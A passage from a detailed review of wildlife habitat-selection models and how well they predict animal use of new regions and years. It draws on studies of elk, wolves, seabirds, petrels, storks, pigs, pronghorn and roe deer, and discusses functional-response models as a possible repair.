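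The 24 configurations combined eight algorithms with three ways of choosing the "available" points. The simplest algorithm was a regression of the same exponential form as a standard RSF. Others combined hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, which can capture curved relationships and interactions that a plain regression misses. Two algorithms explicitly accounted for the closeness of successive locations. The researchers drew available points at random across the whole area of the tracks, within a set distance of each recorded location, or along simulated tracks generated without regard to habitat. The set distance ranged from 25 km for crabeater seals to 386 km for grey-headed albatrosses.

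To test transfer in time, they left out one year of a population's tracks, fitted the model to the other years and predicted the missing one. They did this 85 times for each configuration. To test transfer in space, they fitted the model to all of one population's tracks and predicted another population of the same species at the same stage of breeding. They ran 42 of these tests for each configuration, covering seven of the ten species. They scored the predictions with the Continuous Boyce Index, on which chance gives 0.

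The models transferred successfully to other time periods. Boosted regression trees with points drawn across the whole area performed best, averaging 0.793, and two other tree methods came close. All eight algorithms averaged above 0.57 with points drawn this way.

The models transferred poorly in space. The best configuration had an average score of only 0.357 and was detectably better than just 13 of the other 23. Every configuration scored below 0 in at least nine of its 42 tests (21%) and below 0.5 in over 40% of them. Success in time also didn't indicate which method to use in space. The configuration with the best average in space ranked 15th in time by median score, and the best one in time ranked tenth in space.

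The comparison is not quite like for like, because the spatial tests covered fewer species. Most of the tests across time were also fairly easy, since the models predicted a year next to one used for training. Depth, seabed slope and distance to the continental shelf don't change from year to year, so a flexible model could predict a new year well partly by fitting the specific places the colony visits. It would lose that advantage in another ocean region.

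New animals alone do not explain why predictions were worse in new places. Tags rarely last for several years, so the tests in other years also included animals whose data had not been used to fit the model. Accuracy fell little for these animals as long as they came from the same population and region.

The choice of available points strongly affected predictions, even for new times in the animals' home waters. There, boosted regression trees averaged 0.793 with available points drawn from the whole area, but below zero with points drawn near each location. Wilson and colleagues think nearby points resemble the used ones too closely for most algorithms to tell them apart. Scale may also matter, as it does in the difference between where a roe deer settles and what it uses inside its home range. A model can learn which patch a penguin prefers within a day's swim without learning which part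 of the ocean it will swim to.

Neither novelty nor the amount of training data explained much of the variation in scores on the spatial tests. Wilson and colleagues measured novelty as the distance, across all the features at once, from each test point to the most similar point in the training data. A model fitted to seas between 2 and 6 °C, for example, has no data on what the animal does at 10 °C. In the tests on new time periods, the scores of most methods fell as novelty rose, even though those tests involved less novelty on average than the spatial ones.

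That result means the failures can't be explained simply by unfamiliar ocean conditions, but it doesn't rule out a functional response or differences in prey, predators and competitors. The novelty measure detects conditions that are missing from the training data, but not changes in how common familiar conditions are. If a meadow grows from 20% to 90% of a range, every hectare of it still resembles ground in the training data, so its novelty is zero, yet the selection coefficient may reverse.

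### Seventy-two transfers between elk herds

In *Modeling broad-scale patterns of elk summer resource selection in Montana*, Ranglack, Proffitt and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate resource selection function (RSF) to each of nine elk herds in southwest Montana, using 83,946 summer locations from 339 females. They then applied each herd's model to the other eight herds, giving 72 transfers within one region with the same species, sex, season and scoring method.

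Every model had a rank correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 on the herd it was fitted to. On other herds, the average was 0.51. Of the 72 transfers, 27 scored 0.90 or higher and 15 scored below zero. The model for the Sapphires herd scored 1.00 on its own herd and 0.99 on the Bitterroot East Fork herd, but −0.92 on the Madison Valley herd and −0.93 on the Pioneers herd. A manager could not have predicted those two failures from the model's score on its own herd.

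The coefficients suggest what went wrong. All nine herds selected greener ground, though to different degrees, but five selected areas farther from roads and four selected areas nearer to them. A model fitted to one of those five herds gets the direction of the effect of roads wrong when applied to one of the other four.

Ranglack and colleagues say that geography and habitat similarity mostly explain which transfers worked. Their example is the Bitterroot West Fork herd, whose range is 84% forest. Half of the other herds' models predicted this herd worse than chance. One of those, from the Blacktail herd, whose range is only 37% forest, scored −0.73. The model from the East Fork herd, which neighbours the West Fork herd, scored 0.99.

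This can't be the whole explanation, because some transfers failed in only one direction. The Sapphires model scored −0.92 on Madison Valley, but the Madison Valley model scored 0.66 on the Sapphires. The distance between two ranges is the same in both directions, and so is any simple measure of their similarity. The herd that supplied the data, or the model fitted to it, must also matter. The East Fork and Pioneers ranges have similar forest cover (70% and 69%) and average greenness, but transfers between them failed in both directions, scoring −0.26 and −0.08.

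Combining herds improved predictions greatly, but only when the researchers pooled the data. They fitted a single model to the locations of eight herds and used it to predict the ninth, with scores ranging from 0.70 to 1.00 and averaging 0.94. A "consensus" model, which averaged the coefficients of the separate herds' models, scored only 0.67 on average and −0.71 on the West Fork herd. Averaging cancels out coefficients of opposite sign, whereas the pooled model could use data from the whole range of conditions in the region at once. The researchers appear to have chosen the pooled model's variables using all nine herds, so the test on the ninth was not completely independent, but the gain is still too large to dismiss.

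An earlier test in northeast Oregon used the same two landscapes throughout and varied the time of year. In *Validation of Elk Resource Selection Models with Spatially Independent Data*, Coe, Johnson and colleagues (2011) applied nine monthly or seasonal models from one landscape to elk in the other, over three years. Five models, covering parts of spring, late summer and early autumn, did well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 between predicted and observed use. The other four, three from summer and one from mid-autumn, had correlations between −0.57 and 0.14.

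Distance can't explain this, because the two landscapes were equally far apart in every season. Coe and colleagues note that the successful models covered periods when forage was limited. Perhaps hungry elk behave more alike in different places because they have fewer acceptable options, while well-fed elk can be selective about other things. This is plausible, but nine models are too few to confirm a pattern that the researchers noticed afterwards.

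### Storks choosing a home and storks choosing a meal

Results for white storks in Germany depend heavily on what the model is used to predict. For *Home Range Size and Resource Use of Breeding and Non-breeding White Storks*, Zurell, von Wehrden and colleagues (2018) tracked storks in three regions less than 100 km apart. Pasture covers 6% of the land around Loburg, 25% around Beuster and 31% in the Drömling marshes.

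One set of models compared each stork's home range with a randomly placed area of the same shape. Another compared the spots where a stork was feeding, identified from its body movements, with random points nearby. The score for both was the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen used place above a randomly chosen comparison place. Random guessing would score 0.5, and ecologists usually regard anything above 0.7 as useful.

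For breeding storks, home-range models from each region scored above 0.7 in the others, although the importance of particular habitats varied. The feeding models scored only 0.56 to 0.66 in other regions. Zurell and colleagues describe them as poorly transferable, but they were not very accurate in their own regions either, where they scored 0.62 to 0.67. Where a stork feeds within a kilometre may depend on frogs, mowing or other storks, none of which appear on a land-cover map.

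A model can also fail to transfer between animals in the same region. Storks that had not bred, or had lost their brood, ranged much further than breeders. A model based on the home ranges of these birds at Loburg did worse than chance at predicting those of breeding storks. But the model used only six home ranges, so its failure is weak evidence that the two groups have different preferences.

### Wolves returning to Wisconsin

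Gray wolves began to recolonise northern Wisconsin in the late 1970s, which gave ecologists a chance to predict where new packs would settle and later check their predictions. David Mladenoff and his collaborators built a model from packs they tracked between 1979 and 1992. It rated land from 0 to 100%, based largely on road density. Land with less than 0.45 km of road per square kilometre generally rated above 50%, which counted as favourable.

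Mladenoff, Sickley and Wydeven (1999), in *Predicting gray wolf landscape recolonization*, checked the model against 23 packs that had established themselves between 1993 and 1997. Eighteen of them, or 78%, were in favourable areas. After adjusting for how much of each class of land was available, the new packs' order of preference for the six classes nearly matched the model's, except that the model's top class came third. This tested transfer to new packs and newly occupied ground in the same region, which is an easier test than applying the model in another state.

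The success didn't last, according to *Prediction Failure of a Wolf Landscape Model* (Mech, 2006). Of 101 territories found between 1993 and 2004, 60 were on land rated below 50%, and 22 of those were on land rated below 10%. More than a third of the favourable land still had no known pack. Mech used a crude method, laying a transparent copy of the territory map over the suitability map and reading off the ratings by eye. But the 54 territories with radio-tracking data gave similar results.

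The modellers objected that Mech had not considered how much land of each rating was available. Mech replied in *Mladenoff et al. Rebut Lacks Supportive Data* (2006) that if packs settled on poorly rated land because there was so much of it, the ratings were less useful. The two sides were partly asking different questions. If land rated below 10% made up half of the region, half of the packs would be expected to settle there by chance. A share of 22% would be less than half of that, so the model would have ranked the land correctly. But the rating would still have badly misled a farmer who read it as a forecast that wolves were unlikely to come.

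There is also reason to expect such a model to become less accurate over time. Sickley and Wydeven (2008) report that Wisconsin had fewer than 50 wolves in 1980 and more than 500 in 2007, and suggest that the factors behind habitat selection may change once the best habitat is full. A young wolf looking for a territory in 2004 could not choose land that another pack already held, however the map rated it.

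### Petrels in three oceans

The clearest failure involved grey petrels, seabirds that nest on remote islands and disperse over the open ocean. In *Poor Transferability of Species Distribution Models for a Pelagic Predator*, Torres, Sutton and colleagues (2015) tracked birds outside the breeding season with small light-recording tags. Birds from Antipodes Island, south-east of New Zealand, went to the central South Pacific, while those from the Kerguelen Islands went to the south-east Indian Ocean. The researchers fitted a model to each population and a third to both.

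The Antipodes model had a rank correlation of 0.99 on withheld locations from its own population, and the Kerguelen model had 0.96 on withheld locations from its own. The Antipodes model scored only 0.02 on Kerguelen birds, and the Kerguelen model scored −0.57 on Antipodes birds. Both models scored below zero on a third population, from Marion Island, where the combined model did worst, at −0.66.

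Besides the rank score, Torres and colleagues calculated the correlation between predicted suitability and whether each point was used or available, which takes account of the size of the predictions. The correlation fell from 0.81 and 0.65 in the regions where the models were fitted to almost exactly zero when they applied each model to the other region, so a quirk of the rank score can't explain the failure.

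The samples were small, with 18 tagged birds from Antipodes, nine from Kerguelen and four from Marion, and the tags were accurate only to within about 190 km. Longline fishing kills many petrels, and the models mistakenly placed the Marion birds in waters with little of it, while the tracks showed them where fishing was heavy.

### The results side by side

The scores in this table measure different things, so it makes sense to compare them within a row but not between rows.

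| Study and animal | Fitted to | Tested on | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells and colleagues, grizzly bears | Northern Continental Divide | Three nearby ecosystems | Rank correlation | 0.96 to 1.0 overall; −0.41 for Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak males in summer |
| Wilson and colleagues, seabirds and marine mammals | Other years, same population | A withheld year | Boyce index | Best average 0.793 |
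| Wilson and colleagues, seabirds and marine mammals | One population | Another population | Boyce index | Best average 0.357 |
| Ranglack and colleagues, elk | One Montana herd | Each of eight others | Rank correlation | −0.93 to 1.00, average 0.51 |
| Ranglack and colleagues, elk | Eight herds pooled | The ninth | Rank correlation | 0.70 to 1.00, average 0.94 |
| Coe and colleagues, elk | One Oregon landscape | Another nearby | Correlation of predicted and observed use | 0.81 to 0.95 in five periods; −0.57 to 0.14 in four |
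| Zurell and colleagues, breeding storks' home ranges | One German region | Two others | AUC | Above 0.7 |
| Zurell and colleagues, breeding storks' feeding sites | One German region | Two others | AUC | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Mladenoff and colleagues, wolves | Wisconsin packs, 1979–1992 | New packs, 1993–1997 | Share on favourable land | 18 of 23 |
| Mech, wolves | The same model | Packs found 1993–2004 | Share on favourable land | 41 of 101 |
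| Torres and colleagues, grey petrels | One or two island populations | Another population | Rank correlation | −0.66 to 0.02 |

### What separates the successes from the failures

Distance is part of the reason some models failed. The petrel models failed when applied across whole ocean basins, while the bear models mostly worked in neighbouring ecosystems. Sells and colleagues expect accuracy to decline farther from their study area. But distance brings so many other changes that it explains little by itself, and the Montana elk models failed badly even within the southwest of the state.

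Shared habitat is a more likely explanation. The bears used to fit the models lived in an area that spans several ecological regions, including some of the moist forest that covers the whole of the Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak and some of the drier mountain country that makes up nearly all of Yellowstone. The models were therefore fitted to data from some of the same kinds of habitat as each destination. The pooled elk model probably succeeded for the same reason, because its eight herds between them had lived in most of the conditions that the ninth herd faced.

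If that is right, the variety of the training landscapes matters more than the number of animals. The elk results support this, since the pooled and consensus models used the same animals and differed only in how the researchers combined them. In the Southern Ocean, more training data made no consistent difference to how well models predicted new places. More variety does not always help, though. Adding a second petrel population made the prediction for Marion Island worse, perhaps because two populations are too few to reveal how the birds' habits vary with the ocean around them.

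Models also did better on coarser tests. They were better at predicting where a stork would live than where it would feed, and better at ranking land for a bear's whole active season than for every season and watershed within it. An animal's broad requirements may well be more stable than its daily choices, which would explain part of the difference. Part of it also arises because it's easier to tell a stork's home range from a random piece of countryside, which may be mostly forest, than to tell one spot in a field from another a few hundred metres away.

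A good score on the population a model was fitted to, which is what ecologists most often have, is almost no evidence that the model will predict well elsewhere. All nine elk models and both single-population petrel models scored at least 0.96 on their own populations, yet some of their predictions elsewhere were among the worst reported here.

### Has anyone isolated the functional response?

None of these studies did. Several of the researchers reasonably suspected it, but none of them could rule out every other explanation.

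Torres and colleagues put the most weight on availability as the reason for poor transfer. The two petrel populations responded to nearly the same set of ocean features, and both used water with a similar depth of surface mixing. That was the deepest mixing available in the Indian Ocean, but in the Pacific it was a shallow band between two deeper areas. The same water could therefore look like a preference for deep mixing in the Indian Ocean and for shallow mixing in the Pacific, as a functional response would produce. However, the populations also differed in their response to sea-floor depth, and the researchers accept that diet, prey or contact with fishing boats might be responsible.

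In seven of the nine Montana elk herds, the model fitted better when the effect of roads could vary with greenness. Elk tended to avoid roads where the ground was less green but largely ignored them where it was greener. A model without this interaction would therefore make a herd with plenty of green ground seem more tolerant of roads, even if elk in every herd followed the same rule. Ranglack and colleagues checked only whether the interaction improved the fit within each dataset, not whether it raised any of the 15 negative transfer scores above zero.

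It is hard to tell why the models failed to transfer between the East Fork and Pioneers elk herds. Differences in availability could be the cause, even though the two ranges have similar forest cover and greenness. The Pioneers range is about 300 metres higher on average, and both models include a curve for elevation. If elk favour the middle slopes of whatever range they live on, a curve fitted to the lower range would predict use of the wrong slopes in the higher one. A comparison of habitat types would miss this effect of availability because it leaves out elevation.

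Rank scores make the problem harder still, because a coefficient can shrink a great deal without changing the order of the habitats. A model can therefore score well in a new place even when the animals have a strong functional response. If it scores poorly, the cause could be any change large enough to alter the ranking.

To isolate the animals' response to availability, researchers would have to predict the *amount* of use in each habitat, then check whether, among places with similar food, predators and people, the errors are larger where availability has changed more. They could also let the coefficients vary with availability and measure how much the error shrinks.

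## Does modelling the response to availability repair the predictions?

If selection coefficients shift with availability in a regular way, an ecologist can estimate the shift and build it into the model. Generalised functional response (GFR) models do this. In simulations, where animals follow the same rules in every landscape, GFR models have predicted habitat use in new landscapes better than models that ignore availability. With real animals the gains have been smaller and less consistent, and a comparison using Canadian elk data found no reliable gain.

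### A coefficient that depends on the landscape

The animal that spends 72% of its time in meadow, however much meadow there is, makes a convenient first case. Its coefficient for meadow is 2.33 where meadow covers 20% of the land and 0.94 where it covers half. A GFR model replaces the single fixed number with a formula:

β = γ + δr,

where r is meadow's share of the area, γ is a baseline, and δ is the change in the coefficient as meadow spreads. Two landscapes are just enough to draw this line, and here they give β = 3.26 − 4.62r. To predict a third landscape, the analyst reads r off a map, calculates β and goes on as before. The new landscape doesn't have to supply any tracks.

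| Meadow's share of the area | Actual use of meadow | Predicted with the fixed coefficient from r = 20% | Predicted with β = 3.26 − 4.62r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 91% | 72% |
| 72% | 72% | 96% | 71% |
| 90% | 72% | 99% | 78% |
| 98% | 72% | nearly 100% | 93% |

The first row doesn't test the formula, because that landscape was among those used to fit the line. In the next two rows, the formula cuts the error from 24 percentage points to 1 and from 27 to 6. In the last row the error is still 21 points, because the true coefficient falls more and more steeply as meadow comes to cover the whole area, and a straight line can't match that curve.

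### Food and cover

Matthiopoulos and colleagues wrote the model for any number of features. Take two, food (u) and cover (v), measured in every cell of a map, and let ū and v̄ be their averages over the whole landscape. A standard RSF scores a cell by β₁u + β₂v. The GFR model makes each of these coefficients depend on both averages:

β₁ = γ₁ + δ₁₁ū + δ₁₂v̄

β₂ = γ₂ + δ₂₁ū + δ₂₂v̄

A negative δ₁₁ means that food has less influence on where the animals go when the landscape is full of it. A positive δ₁₂ means that food attracts them more strongly when there is plenty of cover around. Putting the formulas into the RSF gives

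ln w = γ₁u + γ₂v + δ₁₁uū + δ₁₂uv̄ + δ₂₁vū + δ₂₂vv̄.

Each of the four new terms multiplies a cell's own value by an average for its landscape. These are interaction terms, which ordinary regression software can fit. The full model also lets each landscape's baseline vary with ū and v̄.

The averages ū and v̄ are constant within a landscape, so tracks from only one landscape can't separate γ₁ from the δ's, because any combination that adds up to the right β₁ fits equally well. The analyst needs tracks from several landscapes with different averages.

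Averages are enough under a simplifying assumption, even though two landscapes with the same average food can have it spread very differently. Matthiopoulos and colleagues began with a more general model, in which each coefficient depends on the share of land taken up by every combination of food and cover. With ten levels of each, there would be 100 combinations, and so 100 numbers to estimate for every coefficient. They reduced this by assuming that a combination's influence changes smoothly with its food and cover. If the influence follows a straight line, only the averages remain in the sum. If it follows a curve with a squared term, the average of the squared values matters too, and together with the plain average it measures how unevenly the landscape's food is spread. A "second-order" GFR model includes these extra averages, which gives it 15 terms for food and cover, compared with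 nine in the first-order model.

### Ten landscapes to learn from, three to predict

To test the idea, Matthiopoulos and colleagues simulated an animal that alternates between feeding and hiding. *Transferable species distribution modelling* (Aldossari, 2023) describes the rules. When hungry, the animal moves towards more food and eats faster where food is richer, up to a maximum rate. Once it has stored enough energy, it moves towards more cover and stays there until its reserves fall below a second threshold. These rules were the same in every landscape, so any change in the fitted coefficients came from the surroundings.

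The researchers varied the overall amounts of food and cover between 1 and 100 units, collected data from ten training landscapes, and fitted four models to the data. One was a *random-effects* model, which gives each landscape its own coefficients that vary around a common average. These coefficients can describe the landscapes in the data, but predictions for a new landscape can use only the average. The other three were a first-order GFR model, a second-order GFR model, and a first-order GFR model with random coefficients.

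They then predicted the animal's use of three new landscapes with each model, and compared the predictions with a smooth surface fitted to its actual use of each landscape.

| Test landscape | Food and cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the training range | 50 and 50 | All four models did equally well |
| Inside the range, away from the middle | 80 and 60 | All three GFR models did considerably better than the random-effects model |
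| Outside the range | 120 and 120 | All did poorly, but the second-order GFR and the one with random coefficients held up better |

The tie on the average landscape is expected, because an average coefficient suits an average landscape. For the same reason, an ecologist who tests a GFR model on a typical landscape is unlikely to see any benefit. Only the second result supports modelling the response to availability, and no change in the animal confounds it. But the researchers tried only one landscape of each kind, and they used two features, far fewer than most field studies use.

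### Eleven wolves from five packs

In the same paper, Matthiopoulos and colleagues tried the method on summer tracking data from 11 wolves. The models used land cover type and three continuous features, which Aldossari lists as slope, distance to an edge and distance to places that people use heavily. The researchers fitted a random-effects model and a first-order GFR model to ten wolves, predicted the eleventh, and repeated this with each wolf left out in turn. They compared the predictions with a model fitted to the left-out wolf's own data. The GFR model came closer than the random-effects model for eight of the 11 wolves.

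This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two models were equally good and each wolf were equally likely to favour either one, a given model would still perform better for eight or more wolves in about 11% of such experiments. The wolves also weren't independent, because they belonged to only five packs, and packmates share a territory. To measure availability, the researchers drew just one random point per recorded location, while current guidance recommends at least ten.

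Matthiopoulos and colleagues regard the test as "rather strenuous", since the model had to estimate a trend in the coefficients from five neighbouring territories that may not have differed much. That is fair for estimating the trend. With three continuous features, each coefficient requires a baseline and three δ's, and five packs are barely enough to estimate four numbers. But it was an easy test of transfer, because the wolf to be predicted lived beside the others, often in the same pack, so the model was never tested on an unfamiliar landscape.

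### Elk that didn't follow the population's rule

Researchers tracking elk around Riding Mountain National Park, in Manitoba, compared the same two kinds of model and found no significant difference between them. They examined whether elk select mixed forest differently near roads and avoid roads differently where there is more mixed forest. The GFR model's estimates were slightly better for both, but the p-values for the differences were 0.71 for selection of forest and 0.60 for avoidance of roads.

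They explain this as a trade-off between two sources of error. *Bias* is the error a model makes because it is too simple, however much data it is fitted to. A random-effects model that predicts every new elk from an average coefficient is biased wherever the coefficient depends on availability. *Variance* is how much the estimates would change if the researchers had collared different elk. The GFR model has less bias but more numbers to estimate, so its variance is higher. In Manitoba, the lower bias and higher variance roughly cancelled out.

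The elk results also raise doubts about availability as the main source of error. Both models did worse when individuals differed in how they avoided roads, but neither did worse for elk whose access to roads and forest had changed. A GFR model fitted to a population describes how selection varies across animals in different surroundings. Using it to predict how one animal would respond to a change in its own surroundings assumes that the animal's selection would vary in the same way. An elk that always avoids roads, however much forest is available, won't respond like that, and a plain average may predict its behaviour better.

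Such differences seem to be common. *Landscape context and behavioral clustering*, which followed 103 reintroduced elk in Kentucky from 2020 to 2022, found highly variable responses to several landscape features. According to the study, a functional response that ignores behavioural groups can hide the different strategies within one population. Newediuk (2022), who led the Manitoba study, makes the broader point in the thesis *Understanding internal state to predict habitat selection* that the external environment is only one driver of what animals select.

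### Are more flexible versions better?

Aldossari ran a much larger comparison at the University of Glasgow, including new simulations on 20 landscapes under the food-and-cover rules. Each model made predictions for landscapes left out of the fitting, scored by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

The first-order GFR model had a median score of 0.43. Adding higher-order averages raised the score to 0.59 at the fifth order, but by the ninth order it had fallen to −3.4. This is the bias-variance trade-off again, in a setting where the animal's rules never vary. In the original simulation, the second-order model did better than the first-order one outside the training range, but an ecologist can't keep adding terms and expect the predictions to keep improving.

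Aldossari tried several remedies. One replaced the polynomial terms with local bumps, called radial basis functions, so that data from one part of the range wouldn't distort the curve in another. A second penalised large coefficients. With both changes, the median score on the food-and-cover landscapes reached 0.64. A third put a GFR model at the tip of every branch in a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives median scores for another simulation and two sets of field data, one of them from the same 11 wolves.

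| Data | Fixed coefficients | Original GFR | GFR with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animals responding to food and temperature | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| House-by-house habitat of sparrows in 32 British colonies | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Wolves | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

For each of 40 cells per colony, the sparrow data record whether birds were present and the percentage of grass, bush and roof. The test left out one whole colony at a time, so it comes closer to real transfer than the wolf test does. The original GFR model did slightly better than fixed coefficients on this test, but its scores varied widely between colonies.

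Aldossari concludes that models with fixed coefficients consistently rank at the bottom, but for the wolves the original GFR model had the lower median. The 2011 test favoured the GFR model on the same animals, though it used a different score and compared the GFR model with a random-effects model. The apparent benefit of the GFR model therefore depends on the comparison model and the score.

The random forests scored impressively, but we can't tell how much of the gain comes from modelling availability, because every forest in the comparison included availability terms. The improvement could be due mostly to the tree-based method itself. The wolf score has a further problem, because packmates share nearly the same landscape averages. A tree can use those averages to identify a pack and then predict the wolf left out of the training data from its packmates, which wouldn't work for a pack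 in another mountain range. In the Southern Ocean tests, the tree-based method that best predicted familiar waters ranked only tenth in new ones.

Aldossari also applied the models to the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which counts birds along roadside routes. The new versions predicted biodiversity twice as accurately as either fixed coefficients or the original GFR model. The extra flexibility again seems to have mattered more than the availability terms alone.

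### Many neighbourhoods in one landscape

Few ecologists have tracks from ten landscapes. Paton and Matthiopoulos (2016), in *Defining the scale of habitat availability for models of habitat selection*, proposed a way to get the necessary variety from a single landscape. They treat the surroundings of each map cell as a separate landscape with its own averages, so the coefficients can vary within a study area.

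Their method addresses a dilemma about the scale at which to measure availability. Measuring it over a large region averages together animals that live among very different mixes of habitat, so the model may miss places where animals are unusually common or rare. Paton and Matthiopoulos call this *homogenization*. Using small areas avoids it, but produces coefficients that depend on the particular mix in each area and don't carry over to others. Both problems are likely to be worse where habitat is fragmented or changes sharply over short distances.

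In their simulations, the local GFR approach consistently produced models that transferred better at small scales and were less affected by homogenization at large ones. It also lets researchers with a single study site model the response to availability. But neighbouring cells have overlapping surroundings, so a map of 10,000 cells contains far fewer than 10,000 independent landscapes. The cells also share a climate, predators and a history. A model fitted this way can estimate how animals respond to a local shortage of meadow, but it provides little basis for predicting their response in a region where meadow is scarce everywhere.

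### Pigs, crops and wild food

Pooling existing studies is another way to get variety. Wilber, Chinn and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting functional responses in agro-ecosystems from animal movement data to improve management*, combined GPS data on 326 wild pigs from 24 studies in seven US states. Wild pigs are invasive and damage crops, and the researchers wanted to predict where the damage would be worst. The studies had recorded locations at different intervals, so the researchers first fitted a continuous path to each pig's locations. They used the paths to calculate how long each pig spent in crops each month and how often it visited them.

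Where crops were scarce, visits to them rose faster than the crops' share of the land. So pigs selected crops more strongly as crops became more common, like the Norwegian moose with their preferred habitats and unlike the red deer with pasture. The response was weaker where satellite images indicated plenty of wild vegetation to eat. This supports letting the coefficient for one habitat depend on the availability of the others, as GFR models do. A model with crop area as its only measure of availability would overstate how much pigs respond to new fields where wild food is plentiful.

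The measured features explained 50% of the variation in time spent in crops and 44% of the variation in visits. Adding the identity of each pig raised these figures to 60% and 67%. A manager in a new county can measure crop area and vegetation, but can't know the habits of pigs nobody has tracked. All these percentages describe how well the models fitted the pigs used to build them, not how well they predict the behavior of other pigs.

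The models also left out every month in which a pig did not visit crops. Of the 231 pigs with crops in their range, 63 never used them. The results therefore describe how much pigs use crops in the months when they visit them, and a forecast for a new area would also have to predict whether pigs use crops at all.

### A map of every pronghorn in Utah

Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Animal Distribution through Individual Habitat Selection*, applied the idea across a whole state. They tracked 238 pronghorn and fitted a separate RSF for each animal in each season and year. They then used a second set of regressions to explain how the coefficients varied with season, sex, whether the animal migrated, and the resources, conditions and risks in its region. These regressions let them predict coefficients for places without any collared pronghorn, and they mapped 220,000 square kilometres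 in 30-metre cells.

Working in two steps allows researchers to give less weight to unreliable coefficients. According to the study's data files, each coefficient was weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, so one with a standard error of 0.1 had 25 times the weight of one with a standard error of 0.5. This weighting reduces the risk of the false trends that Holbrook and colleagues warned about.

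Winter and colleagues found a "tremendous amount of variation" in the direction and strength of selection, and availability was only one of the factors they used to explain it. They fitted the regressions to data from 2018 to 2020 and made predictions for 2021. Predicting a new year in the same state is a useful test, but it is easier than predicting a new region.

### What the repair costs

The number of landscapes needed grows with the number of features. In a first-order GFR model with ten features, each feature's coefficient has a baseline and ten δ's, which makes 110 numbers, not counting those for the model's own baseline. Estimating them takes at least 11 landscapes with suitably different averages, and estimating them well takes many more. Machine-learning researchers who infer a reward from several environments also need those environments to differ enough. Matthiopoulos and colleagues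 suggest that ecologists with a limited budget track animals at the extremes of a species' range and use the model to predict behaviour in between.

An ecologist with that much data may not need a GFR model to get a useful map. The pooled model for Montana elk had no availability terms, yet it ranked land well for each left-out herd. Such terms are more likely to help someone who needs to know how much animals use each area.

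The other drawback is that the δ's describe how preferences shift without explaining why. Wilber and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they call functional response models "mechanistic" and expect them to hold up better in new conditions than models that merely describe patterns. Northrup and colleagues caution that different behavioural processes can produce the same functional response. The pigs' accelerating use of crops fits Wilber and colleagues' suggestion that pigs switch to crops once these are common enough to be worth the risk, but pigs might also be slow to discover small, scattered fields. The distinction matters for prediction, because ending hunting in the fields would change the pigs' behaviour only if they had been weighing the risk.

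Matthiopoulos and colleagues accept that their formulas are empirical, and propose basing them on animal behaviour and life history instead. In their simulation, all four models did poorly in the landscape with more food and cover than any they had been fitted to. But the simulated animal followed the same rules there as before, eating when hungry and hiding when full, so anyone who knew those rules could have predicted where it would go by simulating them in the new landscape.

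## What else differs between landscapes besides the mix of habitats?

A GFR model predicts the same selection wherever the mix of habitats is the same. But roe deer selected habitats differently in three French forests, even though their home ranges contained the same habitat types, sometimes in similar proportions. A likely reason is that the same mapped habitat type held different food in each forest. Landscapes also differ in how many animals share them and in what those animals remember, and both can change a selection coefficient even when habitat availability stays the same.

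### Same habitats, different choices

Gaudry, Gaillard and colleagues (2018), in *Same habitat types but different use*, tracked 61 female roe deer from April to August, when their energy needs peak because of pregnancy and nursing. Seventeen lived at Chizé in western France, 27 at La Petite Pierre in the Vosges mountains and 17 at Trois-Fontaines in the north-east. The researchers mapped three stages of forest growth: shrubs in regenerating forest, young trees and mature forest.

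They fitted two models of how a deer divides its time. Both made the odds of using a habitat depend on the shares of shrubs and young trees in the deer's home range, which is the idea behind a GFR model. One applied a single formula to all three forests, and the other gave each forest its own. On a measure of fit that penalises complexity, the second did better by 12 points, with a standard error of 5. So a single formula relating use to availability was not enough for all three forests, even though it took account of the whole mix of habitats in each home range.

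At Chizé and La Petite Pierre, the deer avoided shrubs when shrubs covered less than 20% of their home range and strongly selected them when they covered more. This functional response is the opposite of the Norwegian red deer's response to pasture. The deer at Trois-Fontaines showed no functional response. They varied a great deal, and as a group they neither selected nor avoided shrubs.

The fitted model can also compare deer with identical home ranges. If two deer both live in mostly mature forest with a few shrubs, the one at Trois-Fontaines uses the shrubs more than the one at La Petite Pierre. If both have plenty of shrubs, the one at La Petite Pierre uses them more. The response estimated at Chizé could have predicted shrub use at La Petite Pierre, but not at Trois-Fontaines.

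### What "shrub" stands for

Gaudry and colleagues measured the food in each habitat, which few studies of habitat selection do. The table gives the average plant matter in grams per square metre, followed by how often hornbeam occurred. The researchers used hornbeam, a tree, as a sign of good food because its presence in a mother's range is the best single predictor of whether her fawns survive.

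| Habitat | Chizé | La Petite Pierre | Trois-Fontaines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrubs | 127 g, 4.5% | 95 g, 0.5% | 172 g, 24.3% |
| Young trees | 114 g, 10.8% | 96 g, 0.3% | 85 g, 45.5% |
| Mature forest | 61 g, 12.3% | 39 g, 0.4% | 136 g, 36.6% |

At Chizé, shrubs hold twice as much food as mature forest but the least hornbeam, so a deer has to choose between quantity and quality. At La Petite Pierre, food quality is poor everywhere, so it makes sense for a deer to choose whichever habitat has the most food. A deer at Trois-Fontaines has little need to choose carefully, because the mature forest there has more food than the shrubs at Chizé and about eight times as much hornbeam.

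These figures show how a deer with the same goal in every forest can have a different coefficient in each. A deer that wants only bulk might spend time on each hectare in proportion to the plant matter there. Its coefficient for shrubs, compared with mature forest, would then be the logarithm of the ratio of plant matter in shrubs to plant matter in mature forest: 0.73 at Chizé, 0.90 at La Petite Pierre and 0.24 at Trois-Fontaines. If it wanted only hornbeam, and spent its time in proportion to that instead, the coefficients would be −1.0, 0.22 and −0.41, so it would appear to avoid shrubs at Chizé and Trois-Fontaines but select them at La Petite Pierre. Real deer follow neither rule exactly, but an ecologist whose map shows only "shrub" would still find that their coefficients differ between forests even when their goal is the same.

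Most mapped features are stand-ins of this kind, because satellites and land-cover surveys record what is easy to see from above. The Montana grizzly models used greenness, which may be a poor guide to berries in summer, the season when the maps for Selkirk and Cabinet-Yaak males failed. A feature can be a good stand-in where the analyst fits the model but a bad one elsewhere, and the analyst can't detect this from the original data.

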